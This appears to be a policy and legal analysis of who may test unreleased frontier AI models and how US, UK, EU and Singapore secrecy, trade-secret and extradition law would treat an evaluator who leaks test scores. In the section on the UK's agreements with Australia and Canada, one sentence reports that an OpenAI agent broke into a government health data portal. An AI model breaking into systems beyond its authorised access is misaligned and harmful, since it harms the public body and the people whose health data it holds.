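Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter dated 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models or for "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). But Mythos 5 apparently came back only for certain American organisations, Information Age reported,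 while Anthropic coordinated wider access with the US government. Foreign organisations could therefore remain without the model after the legal ban had ended.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that the UK institute had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way, and British officials feared a wider shift towards protectionism.

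The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that de Zoete added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. So Anthropic had not treated the institute worse than other foreign bodies, and the institute had not lost access to every new American model.

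On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people, a senior administration official and someone familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The official's confirmation makes the report more credible, but neither company confirmed it, and nobody has published the request.

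*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the government wanted to ensure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This is a case for having time to fix weaknesses, not an accusation that the British testers leaked anything.

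The official also claimed that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", but Bloomberg called it a change. Both could be partly right. The UK institute had tested several American models before their release, but the US government may have seen each of them first, in which case the September request only made an existing order of access explicit. It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 or came afterwards. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating wider access with the US government, which makes some official influence likely.

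The June order was an export control directive, which Anthropic legally had to obey. As far as the public knows, the September one was only a request, though companies that had been through the June ban had good reason to comply. In both cases, the government kept foreign testers from learning about a model instead of punishing them for disclosing what they knew. This works well for a new model but doesn't stop testers from disclosing what they have already learned from earlier ones.

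In October Reuters, citing the Telegraph, reported that the US government had dropped the request. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly confirmed only that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", The Indian Express reported. Gemini is Google's model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not say that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

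| Model, 2026 | Did the UK institute test it before release? | Who has said so on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes | A UK minister; also Anthropic, for Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The institute's director and the Cabinet Office |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | The institute's director |
| Gemini 4 Argon | It was testing the model in October; the starting date is unclear | The UK's AI minister |

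The Cabinet Office's statement about Astra comes from IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Observers disagreed about the significance of withholding the model. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web, thinks that any British AI strategy relying on the UK institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law of that kind could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it would have little effect on a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to anyone in Britain. So far, events only partly support McBride's prediction, because OpenAI gave the institute its strongest model in the same month that Anthropic withheld one.

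By the end of November, the British government was promising to do more with the institute. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked developers to be transparent. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The announcement does not mention Mythos 5.1 or any new right of access, so the institute still seems to depend on what developers and the US government will allow.

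### The agreements with Australia and Canada

The UK signed agreements with other allies while its access to American models became less certain. In April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as Canada, France and Germany, and that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

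Ministers signed the memorandum with Australia in Canberra on 25 May. Under it, the UK and Australian institutes will share research findings and information about the capabilities of frontier models, and work on best practice in evaluation. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the two may exchange staff. It does not mention unreleased models, developers' contracts or any special channel for secrets.

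The UK and Canada renewed their partnership in October. According to the governments' announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, the partnership includes staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities", which could mean testing the same model. The two governments also plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, whose intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets for decades.

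| | US–UK, April 2024 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | UK–Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation work | Shared approach, and at least one joint test of a public model | Best practice in evaluation | Regular exchanges on methods; may coordinate evaluations |
| Staff exchanges | To explore | Possible | To explore |
| Stated limits on sharing | National laws, regulations and contracts | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
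| Channel for sensitive material | None in the summary | None in the announcement | Five Eyes, where appropriate |

The Five Eyes channels have established rules about who may read a document and how they must store it, so a Canadian official who received British test results this way would probably have a security clearance and clear duties under Canadian law. This is stronger protection than a promise between two research institutes. But the announcement doesn't define "sensitive reporting", which may include warnings about attacks and hostile states but not the detailed results of a model evaluation.

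Australia is also in the Five Eyes, so its institute may be able to receive secrets in the same way, although the May announcement does not mention it. Other members of the Network, such as Japan, Kenya and Singapore, are not in the Five Eyes. If the UK sent its most sensitive results only through Five Eyes channels, the UK, the US, Canada and Australia would form an inner group within the Network, and the other members would get what was safe to share more widely.

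If a developer's agreement limits test results to the UK institute, the UK would breach it by sending them to Canada, even over a secure channel and however well the Canadians protected them. Partners may still press for permission to share results. Australia, for example, would have reason to. In September its officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, and they would be interested in any earlier British test that had found similar behaviour.

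## What secrecy laws already require of institute staff

Unlike a memorandum between institutes, a secrecy law can carry criminal penalties, and unlike a developer's contract, it can bind an employee who hasn't signed anything. But legislators wrote most of these laws to protect state secrets or tax returns, so they are poorly suited to protecting an American company's test scores. In the London leak case, the employee has probably committed a secrecy offence if the scores came from the US institute, but probably not if they came directly from the developer.

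### The US Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act is a single section of American criminal law, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021). Congress assembled it in 1948 from three older laws, one of which dealt with income tax information. It covers four groups:

- officers and employees of the United States or of any federal department or agency;
- people acting on behalf of the Federal Housing Finance Agency;
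- certain agents of the Justice Department in antitrust investigations;
- employees of private organisations whom an exchange programme assigns to a federal agency.

The first group includes the US institute's staff and evaluators from other agencies, who may join its tests, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Contractors are not on the list, so if the institute hires a testing firm, the firm's employees normally owe secrecy only under their contracts.

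Former government staff may also fall outside the Act. It applies to anyone "being" an officer or employee, but to private-sector staff who "are or were" on assignment to an agency. The contrast suggests that Congress included former members of the exchange programme and left out former officials. If so, an official could disclose protected information after resigning without breaking this particular law.

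The Act protects information that officials learn through their jobs if it relates to a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or style of work, among other things. Scores on an unreleased model probably qualify. The company can be from any country, since the text refers to "any person, firm, partnership, corporation, or association". US institute staff who tested an unreleased Mistral model would owe the French company the same secrecy they owe an American one.

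To get a conviction, prosecutors must show that the defendant was a federal officer or employee and disclosed confidential information, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors. A federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Wallington* (1989) that the official must also at least know that the information is confidential. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the disclosure harmed anyone.

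The official faces up to one year in prison, a fine, or both, and also loses the job. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a research project on federal enforcement, lists two for fiscal year 2026. The developer can't bring a case itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that the Act gives companies no right to sue.

### Cooperative research agreements

A federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company, under which both contribute staff, equipment or other resources to research. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the company. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* gives stronger protection to information the company supplies than to information the research produces.

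The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company. This would cover a developer's documents about its safeguards, for example. The ban has no time limit, and the text has no exception for allied governments.

The laboratory's director "may" protect research results for up to five years. The agency can authorise up to 30 years for information, such as nuclear technology, that could reasonably need that long to reach the market. A hacking score that the US institute measures is a research result, so it gets this weaker, discretionary protection. A developer that wants the score kept secret should ask for a promise in the agreement.

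The law on these agreements sets no penalty of its own. But a disclosure it forbids is "not authorized by law", which is the test in the Trade Secrets Act, so an employee who makes one can be punished under that Act.

It is unclear which of the US institute's agreements take this form. Its partnership with Scale AI does, but that concerns a benchmark. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). These could still qualify, because the legal definition covers "any agreement" under which the two sides put resources into specified research, apart from procurement contracts and a few others. In 2024, NIST described the original agreements as a route to "deep collaboration and exploratory research", which sounds like the definition. But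 a memorandum might not commit either side to anything specific, and the agreements are not public.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, may lead to clearer terms. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework for access to the most capable models, subject to confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements. But an executive order cannot create a crime, so punishment for a leak would still depend on the Trade Secrets Act, secrecy law for classified information, or contracts.

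### The Official Secrets Act 1989

British law covers more people than the Trade Secrets Act but fewer kinds of information. The *Official Secrets Act 1989* applies to anyone who "is or has been" a Crown servant or government contractor, so the duty continues after the person leaves. Section 12 defines Crown servants to include everyone employed in the civil service. Government contractors include anyone who provides goods or services for a minister or the civil service, as well as the staff of companies that do so. The Act therefore covers the consultancy specialist, who falls outside the American Act.

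Section 12 also treats people as government contractors if they provide goods or services under an agreement to which a foreign government is a party and which the Secretary of State has certified. In principle, a minister could certify an agreement on joint model testing and so bring private testing firms that work under it within the Act, though the Act would still protect only the subjects it lists.

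Section 1 protects information about the work of the security and intelligence services. Members of those services commit an offence by disclosing any such information, as does anyone a minister has formally notified because their work is connected with the services. A notice lasts five years and is renewable. Other Crown servants and contractors commit an offence only if the disclosure damages the services' work or is likely to. A test that the UK institute ran to support an intelligence agency could fall under section 1, but an ordinary evaluation of a commercial model would not.

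Section 2 protects information about defence, such as weapons, military research and the deployment of the armed forces. A model's score on public hacking challenges is not defence information merely because it might interest an army.

Section 3 matters most for international testing. It protects information relating to international relations, and also confidential information that Britain obtained from another state or an international organisation. "State" includes any organ of a state's government, so it covers the US institute. An international organisation here is one whose members are all states, so a multinational company doesn't count. The protection for confidential information therefore covers an American company's secret if the American government sent it to London in confidence, but not if the company sent it directly.

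Information from a foreign state counts as confidential while the terms on which Britain obtained it require secrecy, or while that state can reasonably expect secrecy. The terms don't have to be a binding contract, so British criminal law could protect results that the US institute sends under the 2024 memorandum with a request to keep them private. The protection presumably ends when the US institute publishes them.

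Prosecutors must also prove damage under section 3. The leak must have had, or been likely to have, one of three effects: endangering British interests abroad, seriously obstructing Britain's promotion or protection of those interests, or endangering British citizens abroad. For confidential information from another state, its confidentiality "may be sufficient" to show that damage was likely. This makes damage easier to prove, but a jury could still decide that leaking one benchmark score was not damaging.

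A defendant can argue that she did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the information was of a protected kind or that disclosing it would be damaging. The Court of Appeal ruled in the case of David Keogh that once a defendant produces some evidence of ignorance, the prosecution has to disprove it. Keogh, a civil servant, went to prison for six months in 2007 after leaking a record of talks about Iraq between George W. Bush and Tony Blair. The Act does not allow a defendant to argue that the disclosure was in the public interest.

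Section 4 covers information whose disclosure results in a crime, or would be likely to, so it could protect some of an evaluator's most dangerous knowledge. Prosecutors don't have to prove any further damage. A working method for getting a model to write malicious software might qualify, even if it came from the institute's own tests on a company's model. A test score alone almost certainly wouldn't, since it doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

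Section 6 does the reverse of section 3, protecting British information on security, defence or international relations that the UK has sent to another state in confidence. Suppose the UK institute sends such material to Kenya, a Kenyan official leaks it, and a British blogger republishes it. The blogger commits an offence if the republication is damaging and he knows, or has reason to believe, that the material is protected, that it leaked and that republishing it would cause damage. The Kenyan official commits no offence under section 6, which applies only to people who receive material after it has leaked.

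The maximum sentence for each of these offences is two years in prison, but a Crown servant or contractor who fails to take reasonable care of a protected document can get only up to three months. Prosecutions usually need the consent of the Attorney General, a member of the government. *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, an older House of Commons Library briefing, put the number of prosecutions at fewer than one a year.

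Under section 15, British citizens and Crown servants can commit the main offences even when they act abroad. The employee in the London leak case would have been just as liable if she had sent her email from Paris. A foreign employee working outside the UK for a British contractor would normally not be liable.

### The National Security Act 2023

Parliament passed the *National Security Act 2023* to deal with spying, and its offences apply to everyone, not just officials and contractors. Section 1 makes it an offence to obtain or disclose protected information for a purpose that the person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. Information is protected if access to it is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect that safety or those interests. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

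Section 2 covers trade secrets and carries a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. A trade secret is information that experts in the field don't generally know, that has commercial value which would fall if it became generally known, and that someone would be expected to protect. A person commits the offence only if they act without permission and know, or have reason to know, that they don't have it. The offence doesn't require any harm to Britain.

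Model weights and a detailed account of a developer's safeguards would almost certainly count as trade secrets. It is less clear whether a test score would, because the information itself must have commercial value. A score might have that value if rivals would pay to learn what a new model can do, but information would not be a trade secret merely because its leak would embarrass the developer.

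The trade secret can belong to an American company. If the whole offence takes place outside the UK, the secret must be in the possession or control of a British national, a UK resident or a British company or association. That limit doesn't apply to an evaluator in London who passes on an American developer's secrets, because she has acted in the UK.

Both offences require a connection with a foreign power. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, this connection exists if, for example, a foreign power instigates, directs or pays for the conduct, or the offender collaborates with one. It also exists if the offender intends to benefit a foreign power, even one that nobody can identify. American economic espionage law has a similar requirement.

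"Foreign power" includes friendly governments and their agencies. If an evaluator in London secretly gave a French institute the design of an American model at its request, she could face prosecution for disclosing a trade secret to a foreign power. An authorised exchange between institutes is safe because the offence covers only unauthorised conduct. But the permission must come from someone entitled to give it, which for a developer's trade secret may be the developer.

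### The European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to its staff. It forbids EU officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave. It mentions information about companies, their business relations and their costs, and it doesn't require the companies to be European. An American developer therefore has clearer protection on paper in Brussels than in London.

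The EU's Staff Regulations forbid unauthorised disclosure of information that staff receive through their work, unless it is already public. An official who breaks this rule faces discipline, from a written warning to dismissal and, in some cases, a reduced pension. The regulations do not provide for imprisonment. A member state could prosecute under its own criminal law, but the EU would usually first have to waive the official's immunity for acts done as part of the job. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate confidentiality duty for the authorities that apply it.

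EU institutions can also owe compensation for breaking professional secrecy. Stanley Adams told the European Commission about anti-competitive conduct by his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, and the Commission let the company see documents that helped identify him. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half of his losses because he had contributed to them by not protecting himself.

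Singapore's Official Secrets Act is closer to the broad secrecy law that Britain abandoned in 1989. It covers current and former government officers, holders of government contracts and people who work for either. It applies to information they get through their position, including information unrelated to defence or diplomacy, and prosecutors don't have to show damage. The usual maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of S$2,000. The Act can cover a foreign company's test results, since protection depends on how the officer obtained them, regardless of who owns them.

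Early, unpublished figures can be secret under this law. In 1994, a Singapore court fined five people, including an official and two journalists, over the leak of an early estimate of the country's economic growth. This resembles the London leak case, in which the press also gets figures before anyone meant to publish them.

Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, so some of its testers may not hold government office. The Act would then apply to them through the government's contracts with the university, or because an official had entrusted them with information in confidence.

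### Freedom of information requests

Secrets can also leave an institute legally, through freedom of information requests. A journalist or a rival company can file one, and the government has to hand over the documents unless an exemption applies. In the United States and Britain, foreigners can file requests too.

A *Statutory Appendix* on the US Supreme Court's website reproduces the two most relevant US disclosure exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. It fits a developer's documents well but doesn't clearly cover the US institute's own measurements. Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires the government to withhold. The law on cooperative research agreements requires this for the company's information. It also lets the laboratory's director exempt government-produced research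 results from disclosure for up to five years. A newspaper's access to the scores could therefore depend on whether the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic legally count as cooperative research.

British law has a similar gap. Section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that a public authority obtained from someone else in confidence. It covers what a developer tells the UK institute, but probably not the scores that the institute measures itself. To withhold those scores, the institute would need section 43, which exempts information likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests. That exemption doesn't apply if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy, and the public has an obvious interest in knowing whether a new model can break into computer networks.

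Section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act lets public bodies withhold confidential information obtained from other states, subject to a public interest test. Section 3 of the Official Secrets Act covers much the same information, so there is an extra ground for keeping results from the US institute secret that doesn't apply to results from a developer. A national security exemption may also apply to hacking tests.

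American agencies normally have to warn a company before they release its confidential information, and the company can go to court to stop them. A British department should consult the company, but the UK Freedom of Information Act gives the company no right to appeal against release. An American developer used to advance warning should ask the UK institute to promise it.

The EU's rules on access to documents protect companies' commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Singapore has no freedom of information law, so the public there has almost no way to obtain documents through access requests.

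The US institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Reporters have more to gain from an information request or a leak when an institute publishes less.

### Which law covers whom

The table shows the main secrecy duty that each legal system places on each kind of evaluator. Some entries are judgements about wording that no court has applied to AI testing.

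| Evaluator | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official of the state's own institute | Trade Secrets Act: up to one year | Official Secrets Act, but only for listed subjects: up to two years | Article 339 and staff rules: discipline | Official Secrets Act: up to two years |
| Contractor to the institute | Contract only, in most cases | Same as an official | Mainly contract | Same as an official |
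| Private firm working only for a developer | Contract only | Contract, unless a foreign power is involved | Contract only | Contract only, in most cases |
| Official whom the state lends to a foreign institute | Trade Secrets Act probably still applies | Official Secrets Act still applies | Staff rules still apply | Official Secrets Act probably still applies |
| Foreign official whom the state hosts | Probably outside the Trade Secrets Act | Possibly a "government contractor" | Secondment rules: mainly the end of the secondment | Probably covered if an officer entrusts her with information |

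A British tester who spends a year at NIST is probably not covered by the Trade Secrets Act unless the American government formally appoints her. Without an appointment, she is probably not an "employee of the United States", and the Act's exchange programme is for staff of private organisations, not foreign governments. British law fills much of this gap because she is still a Crown servant, and through that position she learns secrets that come from another state. If she leaks them in Maryland, she may have committed an offence under British law.

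The largest gap in coverage is private firms that developers hire directly. None of the ordinary official secrecy laws applies to this work, though the firm may know more about the model than any institute does. The National Security Act would cover a spy in the firm's London office but not an employee who talked to a newspaper.

### Scores that came straight from the developer's model

In the basic version of the London leak case, the UK institute measures the scores itself. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't apply, because the employee has never worked for the American government.

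The Official Secrets Act covers her as a civil servant but probably doesn't cover the scores she leaked. They are not about defence or the work of the intelligence services, and they contain no method that would help a criminal. They also did not come from another state, and that would be true even if the contract described them as the developer's confidential information, because the developer is a company.

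The prosecution's best argument is that the scores relate to "international relations", but a court would probably reject it. The Act defines the term to include any matter relating to another state that is capable of affecting Britain's relations with it. The White House has intervened over who may test American models, so a leak could cause trouble between the two governments. But a model's hacking score is a fact about a company's product. If section 3 covered every fact that annoyed the US government, it would cover a huge amount of ordinary business information, and Parliament passed the 1989 Act to make official secrecy narrower.

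The National Security Act doesn't cover this disclosure, because the employee gave the scores to a reporter, took no money and had no dealings with a foreign power. If a foreign agency had asked her for the scores, she might face up to 14 years in prison for disclosing a trade secret.

She could still lose her job. Prosecutors could also consider charging her with misconduct in public office, a common-law offence that the government set out to replace in 2025. They have used it against officials who sold stories to newspapers, but it would be a doubtful choice for one unpaid leak. So the developer can't count on British criminal law to protect scores that it let the UK institute measure. This gap also matters for other companies, such as Microsoft, which announced its own testing agreement with the UK institute in May 2026, according to Fox Business.

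### Scores that came from the US institute

Now suppose the US institute tests the same model, sends its scores to the UK institute and asks it to keep them confidential. The employee leaks them to the same reporter. Section 3 applies, even though the scores may be identical, because she has disclosed confidential information that Britain obtained from another state and that she had because of her job.

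The prosecution would still have to prove likely damage. It could argue that the scores were confidential and that the US institute might stop sharing results, which Britain needs to understand threats from abroad. The defence would reply that similar scores appeared in public reports in 2024 and that the developer planned to publish these ones within weeks. The prosecution probably has the better case, especially if she had seen a clear warning on the file. Its case would be weaker if the US institute had sent a spreadsheet with no mention of secrecy.

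The reporter may also have committed an offence. Section 5 applies to people who receive protected information from a Crown servant who had no authority to disclose it. To be guilty, he would have to know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that the information was protected, that it came from such a leak and that publishing it would be damaging. In the basic version, section 3 doesn't protect the scores, so section 5 doesn't apply to him.

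A developer could use this difference by sending sensitive results to the UK institute only through the US institute. The results would gain criminal-law protection in Britain and an extra ground for refusing freedom of information requests. But the developer would depend on the US government to pass them on, and the UK institute would be less independent, because it would be reading American results instead of producing its own.

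Under the Trade Secrets Act, an American official needs legal authority to disclose a company's confidential information, even to an ally. If the testing agreement counts as cooperative research, the official may not send the British government the developer's own trade secrets, such as documents about its safeguards, because the ban on disclosing them has no exception for foreign governments. The scores are easier to share because the institute produced them, but the official should still check what the agreement promised the developer before sending them.

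## Prosecuting an evaluator in another country

British secrecy law probably doesn't cover the London leak, so the developer may ask American prosecutors to bring charges. They would need an American offence that covers what the employee did in London, evidence to convict her, and a way to bring her before an American court. They would also have to overcome any immunity she has as a British official. Their case would be weak because she took no money and gave the scores to a reporter. Even with a stronger charge, a British court would probably refuse to extradite her.

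### The American trade secret offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes. Section 1831 of the federal criminal code covers stealing trade secrets for a foreign power. It carries up to 15 years in prison and, since 2013, a fine of up to $5 million for an individual, according to the text on GovInfo. Section 1832 covers theft for commercial benefit and carries up to 10 years. Someone who copies or sends a secret without permission can commit either crime, even if the owner still has the original.

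The Act defines a trade secret much as the British *National Security Act 2023* does, except that the owner must actually have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The scores could qualify, but because the UK institute measured them, the developer might not own them unless the testing agreement gives it ownership.

Intent is a bigger obstacle. Section 1832, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant meant to convert the secret "to the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner" and that she intended or knew that the offence would injure the owner. The employee may well have known that the leak would hurt the developer. Prosecutors could argue that she meant the newspaper to profit, but a jury might believe that she only wanted to warn the public.

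Section 1831 doesn't require an economic benefit. It applies when the intended beneficiary is a foreign power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). Britain is a foreign power in American law, but the leak damages its government's access to models. Section 1831 would fit her much better if she had sent the scores to a French agency that wanted them.

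Prosecutors could try charging the London employee with federal fraud. In *Carpenter v United States* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a Wall Street Journal columnist who leaked the contents of forthcoming columns to stock traders, because the newspaper's confidential information was its property. But the traders had shared their profits with him, and the London employee had no scheme to make money. Federal hacking law doesn't fit her conduct either, because the Court held in *Van Buren v United States* (2021) that people who misuse information they were entitled to access don't exceed their authorised access to a computer.

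### When the trade secret offences apply abroad

Section 1837 extends both trade secret offences to conduct outside the United States if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States (Counsel Stack, *Applicability to conduct outside the United States*). The Department of Justice's *1140. Extraterritoriality*, an archived guide for prosecutors, explains that Congress wanted some link to the country.

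An American who worked at the UK institute would have that link to the United States wherever he was. The British employee has it only if someone, not necessarily her, did something in the United States that furthered the leak. The model ran on American servers during the tests, but the developer had authorised those tests, and running them didn't further the leak unless she was already planning it. Prosecutors might also point to American readers who opened the newspaper's website, but she had already sent the scores to the reporter by then.

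Prosecutors can draw some support from a civil case. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia who took Motorola's secrets with them. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled in 2024 that section 1837 also applies to civil trade secret suits, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality*. The court counted Hytera's marketing of the resulting products in the United States as an act in furtherance. On that reading, conduct in the United States after a foreign theft can bring the theft under American law.

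Clifner (2026), in *Hyter-ritoriality*, disputes that interpretation, arguing that the court wrongly gave "offense", the word in section 1837, the same meaning as "misappropriation", a term from civil trade secret law. Clifner would limit "offense" to the improper acquisition of a secret. The London employee acquired the scores properly, as part of her job, so this reading would make a prosecution even harder.

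Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* objects that private companies can sue without the restraint prosecutors may show when a case would anger another government. That worry is smaller in a criminal case, but a judge may hesitate to read a criminal statute broadly against a foreigner. A court could reasonably decide that publishing an article that Americans happen to read has little in common with selling radios at American trade shows.

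### Collecting the evidence

Some of the evidence would already be in the United States. The developer could hand over its records of who used the test interface and when. If the employee wrote to the reporter through an American email provider, an American court could order the provider to produce the messages, even if it stored them abroad.

The rest of the evidence is in London, including her phone, the institute's computers and the reporter. American prosecutors would have to ask the British government for help under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. An English court can issue a search warrant for a foreign investigation only if the conduct would also be a sufficiently serious crime in Britain. If leaking the scores isn't a British crime, prosecutors may lose evidence as well as the extradition. English law also gives journalists some protection against orders to reveal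 their sources.

The institute could volunteer its own access logs, which would show who had opened the scores, but it would have to remove other developers' secrets first. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations to implement international agreements on sharing information between law enforcement bodies. Those regulations can lift some restrictions on sharing and might speed up the transfer of information British police already hold.

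### Dual criminality and the *Norris* case

To extradite the employee, the United States would send a request to the British government. A judge in London would decide whether the law allows extradition and, if so, send the case to the Home Secretary. The United States doesn't have to prove its case at this stage, but the conduct must be a crime in both countries (the rule of dual criminality) and punishable in both by at least 12 months in prison.

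The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule in *Norris v United States* (2008). Ian Norris had been chief executive of Morgan Crucible, a British maker of carbon products. American prosecutors accused him of fixing prices with competitors and of trying to obstruct their investigation. The Lords ruled that he could not be extradited on the price-fixing charge. Price-fixing was a crime in the United States, but at the time of the alleged conduct it was not a crime in England unless it involved something more, such as lying to customers.

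*Norris* also established how judges compare the two countries' laws. In *El-Khouri (Appellant) v Government of the United States of America (Respondent)*, Lloyd-Jones and Leggatt (2025) describe two methods. Under an offence test, the judge would compare the legal ingredients of the American crime with those of a British one. Under the conduct test, which the Lords chose, the judge asks whether the acts described in the extradition request would amount to any sufficiently serious British crime. Prosecutors seeking the London employee therefore don't need a British offence called theft of trade secrets. They could rely on hacking or fraud if the facts supported it.

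An attempted cover-up can be easier to prosecute than the original act. Norris still faced the obstruction charges, and Britain extradited him in 2010. An American jury then convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice. An evaluator who destroyed evidence after a leak could face similar charges, though if she did it in London, the *El-Khouri* ruling might now give her a better defence.

### Whether English law punishes the leak

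In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court ruled that information is not property under the Theft Act 1968 and so had not been stolen. A Liverpool engineering student had got hold of an exam paper before the exam, read it and meant to return it, and the prosecution accused him of stealing the confidential information in it. Under this ruling, an evaluator who copies the institute's scores onto her own memory stick does not commit theft, though she may if she takes the institute's memory stick.

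In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposed making the misuse of trade secrets a crime. Parliament never did so, but it has passed several narrower laws that cover some of the same conduct.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorised access to data. In 1999 the House of Lords applied it in another American extradition case, involving an American Express employee who had opened customer accounts she had no authority to see. An evaluator who broke into the developer's files could commit this offence, but the London employee had permission to see the scores.

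The Fraud Act 2006 punishes people who dishonestly abuse a position in which others expect them to protect someone's financial interests. They must intend a financial gain for someone or a loss to someone else. British prosecutors could argue that an institute's tester holds such a position and that she meant to cost the developer money. But her job is to judge the developer's product, so she probably isn't expected to protect its finances.

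The trade secrets offence in the *National Security Act 2023* is the closest fit, but its foreign power condition excludes a leak to a reporter. The Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation called the offence "genuinely novel" and warned that someone can meet the condition without contact with a foreign power.

Parliament has since widened the offence. The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe an alternative condition covering acts for the benefit of an organisation that the government has designated for involvement in state threats. The bill passed on 8 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *The New UK National Security Designation Powers* (2026). An evaluator who passed secrets to a hostile state's front company would now be easier to prosecute, but one who leaked them to an ordinary newspaper would not, because the newspaper is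 neither a foreign power nor a designated organisation.

English law therefore probably has no offence that clearly covers the London employee's leak. The best candidate, fraud by abuse of position, would fail for another reason in an extradition case.

### The mirror-image test

Section 137 of the Extradition Act 2003 sets an easier test for acts done in the country requesting extradition than for acts done outside it. If the employee had leaked the scores in Maryland, a British judge would ask whether the same acts would be a crime if done in England. If she leaked them in London, the judge has to reverse the countries and ask whether British law would punish someone for leaking a British developer's secrets in the United States.

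Joseph El-Khouri won his case because of this difference. American prosecutors accused him of making nearly $2 million by trading on inside information about American mergers. He had allegedly received the information and traded on it in the UK, and his only alleged act in the United States was paying for an associate's hotel room in New York. Both sides agreed that the conduct could be insider dealing under British law. But Lloyd-Jones and Leggatt ruled that only the place where he physically acted mattered, rather than the effects on American markets. British insider dealing law wouldn't have covered the same conduct with the two countries reversed, so the Supreme Court quashed the extradition order.

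The London employee could rely on the same argument. A fraud charge wouldn't help the prosecutors, because the United States accepted in *El-Khouri* that Fraud Act offences don't extend to acts abroad. That was a concession, not a ruling, so another government might dispute the point.

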